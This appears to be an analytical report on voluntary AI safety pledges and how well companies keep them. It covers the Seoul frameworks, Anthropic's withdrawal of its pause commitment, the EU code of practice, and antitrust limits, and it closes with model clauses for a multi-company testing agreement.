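The scores are weak evidence of whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent and the other companies 41 per cent. Signing early might have made companies more diligent, but the researchers guess that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they have good reason to do that anyway, to sell them.

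### The Munich accord on election deepfakes

In February 2024, technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference on AI-generated content meant to deceive voters. They promised "reasonable precautions", according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024), which counted 20 signatories, eight of which had executives at the launch. By the first anniversary, 27 companies had signed, according to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), the text of the accord, also committed the companies to telling the public how they were dealing with such content and to working with civil society groups.

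The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, rated the companies on the substance and completeness of their own accounts of their work. Its appendix on method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that the raters assumed good faith and accepted the companies' written claims without checking them against outside information. A company that described its work fully could therefore be rated higher than one that did more but described it briefly.

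The Brennan Center concluded that voluntary commitments are no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight. Its ratings support only part of that conclusion. They can show that companies reported too little, which is itself a failure because the companies had promised transparency, but not how many deceptive videos the companies missed. An election year with few deepfakes wouldn't have proved that the accord worked either, because nobody can know how many there would have been without it.

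The accord's convenor, the Munich Security Conference, stayed involved. It held a discussion between signatories and senior officials in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and helped organise a round table the following February. Such meetings give companies a reason to have something to report, but a convenor that wants the companies to return may hesitate to embarrass them.

### What happened when researchers measured conduct

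An older study of the chemical industry avoided both problems by measuring pollution and comparing companies that had joined a voluntary programme with companies that hadn't.

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Public opinion of chemical companies had collapsed, partly because of the gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required steady reductions in waste but set no amounts, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each year the company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which nobody outside had to check. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and one board member said its gentle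 approach had no force behind it.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and treated plants that emitted more as poor performers.

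Poor performers were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their sectors. This gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Overall, the study found no sign that joining made a company clean up faster, and some sign of the opposite.

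The chemical industry's total emissions make Responsible Care look more effective than its members' record does. Weighted for danger, the industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the industry improved faster after 1990. But the acceleration came from companies outside the program, while members improved at about the same rate as before. Responsible Care may still deserve some credit, because it may have drawn critics' attention to those other companies. AI pledges don't allow such a clean comparison, because most of the leading developers have signed most of the texts, and no law makes them report anything as measurable as pounds of arsenic.

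King and Lenox acknowledge that their study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier. The programme also covered matters, such as emergency planning, that the emissions data don't measure, and the statistical models explained little of the variation between companies.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal government report credited the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. If that is right, the unfavourable findings did more to improve Responsible Care than ten years of signed self-assessments.

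### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are a better test of AI companies than the White House text because they included a specific task with a deadline. As Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) explains, the signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each framework would set thresholds for severe risks. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

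Around the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, nine of the 16 original signatories had a finished framework and xAI had a draft, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other four had published nothing. Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined after Seoul. Of these, Magic had a framework on METR's list, and Nvidia produced one later.

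A company's framework can omit what the company promised to put in it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) records which frameworks include conditions for halting a model's development and which include conditions for halting its deployment. The table sorts the original 16 signatories by those two features.

| Position by December 2025 | Original signatories |
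|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Framework with neither | Cohere |
| Related document, but no framework on METR's list | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework on METR's list | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

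Ten of the 16 companies had done the simplest part of what they promised, and six had put both halves of the hardest part in writing. The Midas Project (2025), a campaigning watchdog, was harsher, judging in February 2025 that ten of the 16 had failed to fulfil every component. It gave six of them an F, and its best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The ten included Meta, even though it had published a framework. The two assessments are compatible because METR recorded whether a document existed, while the Midas Project judged whether it was good enough. The Midas Project's complaint that the risk thresholds were vague is also consistent with METR's findings about missing conditions.

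Some companies had published a safety framework before they pledged to, so their compliance is weak evidence that the pledge changed what they did. *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), OpenAI's report on its own compliance, cites the company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic's policy was older still. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better evidence that the pledge had an effect, because they published in the last days before the Paris summit or as it opened. The deadline is the obvious explanation for that timing. Newer versions are weaker evidence of what companies will do voluntarily, because California's SB 53 now requires these frameworks.

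A dispute over Google in 2025 showed how much discretion the commitments leave a company once it has a framework. In March, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. It said the release was experimental, and published a short card some weeks later. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

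The parliamentarians had the better argument about the purpose of the commitments, because people were already using the model and were exposed to any risks it carried, whether or not Google called it experimental. Google's reading of the text was stronger, since the companies had agreed to be open about their safety work but not how soon after a release they had to publish the details. A scorer would have marked Google down on 1 April but might have given it the point in May.

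### A promise that its author can rewrite

Two months after METR credited Anthropic with both halting conditions, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy, first published in 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

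Anthropic's chief scientist had blamed competition, and the company also cited the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost relayed. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the new version was based on more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it would add measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

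Someone at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, gave a more candid defence in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself "to the mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

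One critic replied in a comment on the same post on the forum LessWrong that the impression hadn't arisen by accident. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now regard every laboratory's safety promises as worthless, reasoning that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, nobody else will.

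Anthropic's written policy had a revision clause, so it amounted to "we will pause, unless we have changed this policy first". Publishing a new version before training past the old limits is consistent with that. What employees reportedly said was much stronger, and the change is plainly inconsistent with it. Their remarks may not have bound the company, but if many employees made them, Anthropic had good reason to correct them or to write the policy to match.

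Anthropic's reasons have some merit. If one developer stops and the others carry on, the most capable models will come from companies that never promised to stop, and the public may be no safer. But this was just as true in 2023. A promise to pause matters only when competitors are pressing ahead, so competition is a poor excuse for dropping the promise, though it was a good reason to make it conditional from the start. Anthropic could have written at the top of the policy that it would pause only if its main rivals accepted similar limits, which would have earned it less admiration but left fewer people feeling deceived.

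Anthropic withdrew a commitment that it had made alone, and one reason it gave was that its rivals were not similarly bound. The withdrawal is a reason to doubt any burdensome promise that the company can cancel by itself, even if several companies make the same promise on the same day, each in its own document. It is weak evidence about a promise that takes effect only when several developers are bound by it, so it does not show that all safety promises are worthless.

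### Which promises companies tend to keep

The table compares six promises, with rough judgments of whether each was specific, cheap, dated or checked. "Checked" means that someone outside the company could see whether it had complied.

| Promise | Specific | Cheap | Dated | Checked | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (2023) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | All 16 companies |
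| Reward outsiders who report flaws (2023) | Yes | Fairly | No | Yes | Average score of 34% |
| Detect insider threats to model weights (2023) | Fairly | No | No | No | Public evidence for one or two of 16 |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Yes | Ten of 16, one of them in draft at the deadline |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Partly | No | No | Barely | Withdrawn |
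| Cut waste under Responsible Care | No | Varied | No | No | Members no faster than non-members |

The best predictor of whether companies kept a promise seems to be how much money or freedom it required. They did what was in their interest anyway and were slower with the rest. Specific wording matters less than one might expect. The promise to reward outsiders was clear and not very expensive, and companies have every reason to advertise a bounty programme, so a poor score there probably means the programme didn't exist. That promise had no deadline, and neither did the one made at Bletchley to give government testers early access. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that three of four developers had reportedly not yet provided that access six months later.

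Most of the evidence for checking comes from outside AI. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful. That body could pass its findings to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But nuclear operators were fewer and faced less competition, so the inspections may not fully explain the body's success. In a later essay for the Tuck School of Business, King lists impartial evaluation, often by third parties, as a feature of programmes that work, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

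Six promises are too few to show how much each feature contributes, especially as the features tend to occur together. A promise to publish a document, for example, is usually specific, easy to keep and easy to check.

When a company makes a new pledge, the useful part of its record is how it treated similarly demanding promises. Suppose Larch has made ten promises. It kept six easy ones and withdrew one that would have delayed a flagship model. The other three depend on events that haven't happened, such as a model reaching a dangerous threshold. Larch might claim to have kept six of the seven promises that came due, or 86 per cent. But if it now promises to hold back its next flagship for 90 days, the only comparable promise is the one it withdrew. One case is weak evidence, but it is more relevant than the six promises Larch kept. Anthropic's record is similar in that it scored highly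 for disclosure at the end of 2024 and withdrew its most demanding promise 14 months later.

None of these studies tests whether a promise is more likely to hold when a more senior person signs it. Wang and colleagues compared companies by when they joined and which industry body they belonged to, but not by who agreed on each company's behalf. Responsible Care required every member's chief executive to sign the annual self-assessment, so the Responsible Care study can't show what difference a junior signature would have made. It does show that a chief executive's signature was not enough to make members outperform non-members when nobody checked the self-assessments.

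Testing whether a signatory's rank affects compliance would require companies that made the same promise through people of different rank. Even then, a company that already intends to comply may be more willing to have its chief executive sign, which would make senior signatures look more effective than they are. In the most convincing design, a convenor would randomly decide which companies must supply a chief executive's signature and which may send a policy head, and inspectors who don't know who signed would check all the companies a year later.

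## Writing the rules on who signs and when the promise takes effect

The drafter of a joint pledge can remove much of the doubt about it before anyone signs by setting rules for which company is the party, who may sign, what proof the signer must bring and when the duties start. These rules usually slow the launch, and some companies will refuse to join because of them.

### The EU code as a worked model

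The European Union had to settle most of these points for its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code sets out one way for providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) to meet their duties under a statute, the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code's three chapters, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the one on safety and security is only for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

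To sign, a provider emails a completed form to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the person signing should be someone with "sufficient authority to bind the provider", such as a senior executive. There is no deadline, and a company that may provide such a model in future can also sign. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal of "intent to adhere". That phrase would be weak in a free-standing pledge, but a signatory of the code also has legal duties that don't depend on its intentions.

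On 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord later that month, were not on the list. The Commission updates the list as it confirms signatures, so it may have changed by December.

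Meta chose not to sign the code and announced its decision on 18 July 2025, according to *AI Act*, a guide to it by the law firm UGGC Avocats.

### What signing changes under the AI Act

The Act's duties apply to a provider whether or not it signs the code. Signing changes how the provider proves that it meets them.

| | Full signatory, such as OpenAI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Apply | Apply | Apply |
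| Proof on safety and security | Following the code | Following the code | Other means |
| Proof on transparency and copyright | Following the code | Other means | Other means |
| The Commission's approach | Checks mainly whether the company follows the code | The same, for safety and security only | May ask for information and access to models more often |

UGGC Avocats overstates the benefit of signing the code by describing it as a presumption of compliance. The Commission says that signatories "may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance". Under article 53 of the Act, a company gains the presumption by following European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards, not by following the code.

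A provider that doesn't sign the code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The European Commission suggests comparing those measures with the ones in the code. Meta, which rejected the code, may therefore still have to compare its measures with it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to punish providers that break the Act. Its powers include demanding documents, examining models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far above the maximum per violation under California's SB 53.

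To fine a provider, the Commission has to show that it broke the Act or obstructed the Commission's investigation. Breaking the code is not enough by itself. A signatory that ignores the code mainly loses its easiest way to prove compliance and gives the Commission a good reason to look more closely. Signing can reduce a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

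The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety and security, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

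By late November the Commission was still collecting information, including from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers urged the EU to go further, with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market.

Bertuzzi also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation goes too far, since Meta refused and broke no rule by doing so. But a company that must choose between signing and closer inspection has less freedom than one invited to the White House. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed, and this pressure probably helps explain why. A purely voluntary pledge has no fines behind it, so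 its signing rules have to be tighter than the EU's.

### Naming the company and the companies it controls

The Commission's public list uses trade names such as "Google" and "Amazon", each of which covers many legal entities. This does little harm, because the Act itself assigns the duties to the provider, defined as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A voluntary pledge has no such rule, so a vague name can leave it unclear which entity made the pledge, as happened when the signatory listed as xAI in the September accord appeared as SpaceX in the December statement.

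A well-drafted form has fields for the signing company's registered name, registration number and country. It also covers affiliates, the other companies in the same group. A subsidiary does not become a party just because its parent signs, but the parent can promise to make the subsidiary comply. A subsidiary can't do the same for its parent. If the fictional developer Larch signs through a research subsidiary and the subsidiary's parent trains the next flagship model, the pledge doesn't cover that model. The safest signatory is therefore the company at the top of the group.

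The form also has to define control. Under a common test, one company controls another if it holds more than half of the other's votes or can appoint most of its directors. A joint venture that Larch and a chip maker own in equal shares would meet neither condition, so the drafter may want to mention joint ventures separately.

Covering affiliates makes a pledge harder to sign. Lawyers for a large corporate group have to check businesses that have nothing to do with AI, and the parent may refuse to bind its rocket or telephone business to a pledge about AI models. The drafter can meet most of this objection by covering affiliates only when they train or release the models the pledge covers. The parent then takes on little extra burden unless it moves the AI work to another company in the group.

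### Asking for proof of approval

An executive's title may not be enough to commit a company to an unusual promise, so a convenor can ask for proof of authority. The most convincing proof is a board resolution with the final text attached. A certificate from the company secretary confirming the board's decision is easier to provide and keeps the minutes private. The Commission's guidance on the EU code mentions neither, which is understandable because a provider would still have to obey the Act if its signature turned out to be unauthorised.

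Board approval takes time. If Larch's directors meet quarterly, a text that arrives the day after a meeting could wait almost three months. The directors may also ask for weaker wording, which annoys the convenor but can be useful, since a company that objects before signing is less likely to discover the difficulty afterwards. A convenor that wants signatures at a summit has to finish the text well before the summit.

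A pledge can also name the officer responsible for keeping it. The EU code's eighth commitment requires providers to allocate four responsibilities, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026): overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. For a voluntary pledge, one named officer and a budget could be enough, though other managers may then treat safety as that officer's job. It is better to name the office than the individual, who may leave.

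### Separating the stages of agreement

A company can help with a draft, confirm the wording, sign and obtain its board's approval on four different days. If the form has a separate line for each step, the steps are hard to confuse. The EU code keeps drafting and signing separate, since experts prepared the text and providers then decided whether to sign it. With a similar form, the Ditchley Foundation could have shown that a company had contributed to the Dumfries House Principles but not signed them. LaCasse would also have had a better source for calling the companies signatories.

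Separating signature from board approval leaves the convenor with less to announce, since "five laboratories have signed" is a better headline than "five laboratories have agreed the wording and two boards have approved it". It also gives companies time to reconsider. A company might even take credit for signing while its board puts off the decision indefinitely. A time limit prevents this by making the signature lapse if the board hasn't approved it within, say, 60 days.

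### Keeping a public register

The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026 and 21 by 1 August, the day before its enforcement powers began. Eight names had gone and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The Commission's page gives no reasons. Most of the eight were little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, which may have withdrawn or may never have provided a general-purpose model. The change had little effect on frontier safety, but outsiders would want an explanation if OpenAI's name disappeared in the same way.

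A useful register therefore keeps its old entries and includes every party. It gives the dates of each signature and board approval, the parts of the text the company accepted, and the date and reason for any departure. Meta announced that it would not sign. But the Commission promised in its FAQ to list only signatories that agreed to be listed, so Nvidia's absence from the page doesn't by itself prove that it never signed.

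The register costs little to run, but it may put companies off joining because leaving would be public. A convenor can offset this by giving early signatories publicity. For its second AI code, on marking AI-generated content, the European Commission set a cut-off of 6 p.m. on 27 July 2026 for inclusion in the first published list. That list had more than 180 organisations, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The cut-off may have helped, but the second code is also open to many more kinds of company than the first, including businesses that only use AI.

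### Allowing a company to sign only part

xAI signed the EU code's safety chapter while attacking the rest. According to The Decoder's *Google and xAI sign EU AI Code of Practice* (2025), it called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". If the Commission had insisted on all three chapters, xAI might have refused them all, as Meta did. Partial signature brought it into the chapter that matters most for catastrophic risk.

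Another company could use the same freedom to avoid the demanding part. Suppose a pledge has one part on publishing a safety policy and another on outside testing. If five developers sign the first part and only one signs the second, the convenor can still announce five signatories. The EU discourages this by not letting a provider that opts out of a chapter use the code to prove compliance on that subject. A company that skips part of a voluntary pledge risks only its reputation, and only if the register shows what it left out.

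One compromise is to require every party to accept a core and make a few other parts optional. The core will probably be less ambitious than the whole text would have been, since even the most reluctant company has to be willing to sign it. Companies can also volunteer for more than is required of them. The EU lets a provider without a systemic-risk model sign the safety chapter, but expects it to specify which of its models it will treat as posing systemic risk.

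### Mergers, amendments and withdrawal

A pledge that binds a named company may no longer cover its models once the company sells them. To prevent this, each party could promise not to complete a merger, or sell the business that trains its models, until the new owner has signed. This gives a buyer something extra to negotiate and could lower the sale price. A milder rule requires the party to tell the registrar about the deal, which costs almost nothing but leaves the buyer free to refuse to sign.

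The AI Office reviews the EU code at least every two years and invites signatories to sign any updated text. No company is bound by changes it hasn't accepted, but some may stay on the old version. Similarly, the Vienna Convention's default is that a treaty amendment doesn't bind a state that hasn't agreed to it. Alternatively, a majority could change the text for everyone. This would keep a single version, but most developers could vote for a test that is expensive for only one of them, so companies will usually want a right to leave if they lose the vote.

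Signatories can withdraw from the EU code at any time. This is tolerable because withdrawing doesn't end any of their duties under the Act. In a voluntary pledge, the same rule would let a company leave as soon as the promise became inconvenient. The revision clause that allowed Anthropic to remove its commitment to pause has much the same weakness.

The notice period for withdrawing from a pledge has to be longer than the delay the pledge requires. Suppose Larch has promised 90 days of outside testing but may withdraw on 30 days' notice. It could hand over its flagship model and give notice on 1 March, then release the model on 31 March. With six months' notice, it would still be bound when the testing ended. The drafter could also provide that withdrawal never affects a model already in testing. But a long notice period can hold a company to a test that has become useless or even dangerous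 to run. A right to suspend one named test for a published reason would deal with that better than a quick exit from the whole pledge.

Giving companies time to prepare is easier to justify. The AI Office has accepted that signatories may need time to put every measure in place, especially on cybersecurity, and that a delay is not necessarily a breach if they act in good faith. A voluntary pledge could set a separate starting date for each duty. Otherwise, a company may put off signing until it fully complies, or sign and immediately be in breach.

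### Making the promise wait for rivals

A company may hesitate to sign first because its rivals could stay out and race. Conditional entry into force deals with that fear. The company signs now, but the promise applies only once enough others have signed.

Suppose Larch and its rival Alder can each follow a safety promise or violate it, with these invented payoffs:

| | Alder complies | Alder violates |
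|---|---|---|
| Larch complies | 3 each | Larch 0, Alder 4 |
| Larch violates | Larch 4, Alder 0 | 1 each |

If the promise bound Larch as soon as it signed, and Alder stayed out and raced, Larch would get 0 for keeping its word instead of the 1 it would have got by racing too. Alder has the same worry, so each may wait forever for the other to sign.

If the promise applies only when both have signed, Larch can safely sign first. If Alder never signs, Larch is not bound and can race, which gives it 1, the same as if it had not signed. If Alder does sign, the two have a chance of getting 3 each.

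After signing, each company still gains a point by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. If Alder complies, Larch gets 4 by violating and 3 by complying. If Alder violates, Larch gets 1 by violating and 0 by complying. Alder faces the same payoffs, so two developers that follow these incentives will sign, cheat and end up with 1 each. Conditional entry protects a company from rivals that stay out, but not from rivals that join and cheat. To remove the incentive to cheat, the pledge also needs a penalty worth more than a point and enough checking to make the penalty likely.

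The drafter can limit the damage by letting a party suspend its own duties when another commits a serious breach. Larch could then move from 0 to 1 once it discovered the breach. But a dispute over whether a breach occurred might end the whole pledge, so the drafter also has to decide who settles these disputes.

#### How many signatures are enough

With more than two developers, the drafter has to choose how many must sign before the pledge takes effect. Suppose five developers each have an 80 per cent chance of signing and decide independently. There is about a 33 per cent chance that all five sign and a 74 per cent chance that at least four do. Requiring only four makes the pledge much more likely to take effect, but it may leave one developer free to race against the others. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. A hesitant company might sign just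 because three others had.

A strict condition for taking effect can delay a treaty or block it altogether. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, needs ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including developed countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States, with about 36 per cent, stayed out, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, and it did so only in 2005. The emissions threshold at least ensured that the protocol covered the countries responsible for most of the group's emissions. An AI pledge could set a similar threshold based on each developer's share of computing power, but companies keep much of that information private.

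Companies may also misuse the time before the promise takes effect. Larch could sign and then rush out an untested model. Under article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying it. A pledge could include a similar interim duty, but it would bind the first signers before their rivals had joined, which is the risk the condition was meant to remove. The interim duty should therefore be light and end on a fixed date.

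The EU code doesn't need any of this. Each provider can sign alone because its competitors in Europe have the same duties under the Act whether or not they sign.

### What competition law allows

A promise that depends on a rival's promise is more clearly an agreement, and competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that judges treat plainly anti-competitive deals, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. People who win damages can normally recover three times their loss, so an agreement that cost customers $100 million could cost the companies $300 million.

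Rivals can usually agree on technical safety standards, run tests together and tell one another about incidents, as long as they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or launch dates. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint evaluation in 2025, they tested only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason. Felstead notes in a longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that companies can also share information through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum.

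An agreement to delay products is much riskier. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause, in which developers stop work on a type of model when tests reveal a dangerous ability, could be the most practical and useful safety measure. But he warns that a court could easily regard it as a restriction of output, one of the classic offences under section 1. OpenAI's charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that is close to building highly capable AI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it, which brings the promise close to an agreement with a rival.

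Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from discussing fees until a client chose an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar claim. They would have a better case if the pause applied to one model, followed a failed test and ended when the developer fixed the fault.

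Even an offer to a competitor can cause antitrust trouble. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which it would stop a price war with its only rival. A commitment such as "We will delay our model if they delay theirs" concerns safety rather than prices, but it has the same structure, so a careful lawyer would want to review it before publication.

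Larch and its rivals considered a 90-day testing pledge. If five developers all promise to wait 90 days before release, they have agreed on a minimum delay. If they instead promise to pass the same tests, a developer that finishes in 40 days can release on the 41st. The second version gives the public less certainty about how long testing will last but is much easier to defend.

Companies that sell in Europe also have to consider Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Commission's guidelines treat an agreement on standards as normally harmless if anyone can take part, the process is transparent, access to the standard is fair and nobody has to comply. A binding pledge doesn't meet the last condition. That doesn't make it illegal, but it means the parties can't rely on the guidelines to treat it as harmless.

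#### Routes to a safer agreement

Developers that want more certainty can work through a standards body. The regular meetings promised in the White House Accord could develop into one. A body with open membership, published minutes and a lawyer present is better protected than a private meeting of six chief executives. In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act also requires judges to assess qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause.

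Developers can also ask the US Department of Justice for a business review, in which the department gives its opinion of a specific plan. Felstead calls this route more onerous than general guidance. The companies have to disclose their plan and wait for the opinion, and a favourable opinion doesn't stop a customer or competitor from suing. The department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead hopes that the FTC's current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, will support new ones. But Ferguson later described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, which makes his support less likely.

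Legislation is the slowest route but the only one that could clearly permit a joint pause. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the research statute to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, for a limited time and subject to review. Congress could also copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts sharing information about cyber threats from competition law. That exemption might already cover some of what developers want to share, but the act has an expiry date, so companies need to check that it is still in force. Companies can lobby together for either change with little legal risk, since American courts protect joint requests to the government.

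#### Whether pledges shut out competitors

Critics suspect that large developers use safety rules to keep small ones out, because fixed costs take a larger share of a small developer's revenue. If the tests in a pledge cost $30 million a year, a developer with $30 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million spends 30 per cent. Large developers may also write the tests to suit their own models.

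In a similar case from another industry, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The association wrote a fire-safety code that many American states and cities adopted as law. The steel makers said plastic conduit was a fire hazard, and may have believed it, but the Supreme Court let a verdict against Allied stand.

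The objection is weaker when a pledge binds only its signatories. A small developer that stays out avoids the cost and can release its models sooner, so the pledge may help it. The pledge shuts it out when something it needs, such as government contracts or access to rented computers, depends on joining. Drafters can reduce that danger by opening the pledge to any developer on the same terms, applying the expensive duties only to the most capable models and giving outsiders a vote on the tests. The EU code does some of this. Its safety chapter applies to few providers, and its signatories include Google and Microsoft as well as much smaller companies such as Pleias and LINAGORA.

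### Model clauses for five laboratories

The clauses below are for five invented developers: Larch, Alder, Rowan, Hazel and Birch. The developers promise to put their most powerful models through the same outside tests, but each keeps control of its own release dates. The registrar keeps the convenor's records. A lawyer would need to adapt the wording to the law that governs the agreement.

1. *Parties.* Each party is the company whose registered name, number and country appear beside its signature. It must be the parent company of its group.

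2. *Affiliates.* A party will ensure that every company it controls follows this agreement when training or releasing a covered model. A company controls another if it holds more than half of the votes or can appoint most of the directors.

3. *Covered models.* A covered model is a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations.

4. *Signature.* The chief executive signs for the party. Within 60 days, the party must send the registrar a board resolution that approves this text. If it does not, its signature lapses.

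5. *Earlier steps.* Nobody commits a company by attending a meeting, commenting on a draft, initialling a page or signing in a personal capacity.

6. *Testing.* Before a party releases a covered model, an outside tester will run the tests in Schedule A, and the party will publish the results.

7. *Responsible officer.* Each party will name the office responsible for clause 6 and give it the staff, money and computing power that the tests require.

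8. *Competition.* Each party decides alone whether and when to release a model. The parties will not discuss release dates, prices or customers. Before this agreement enters into force, they will ask the US Department of Justice for a business review.

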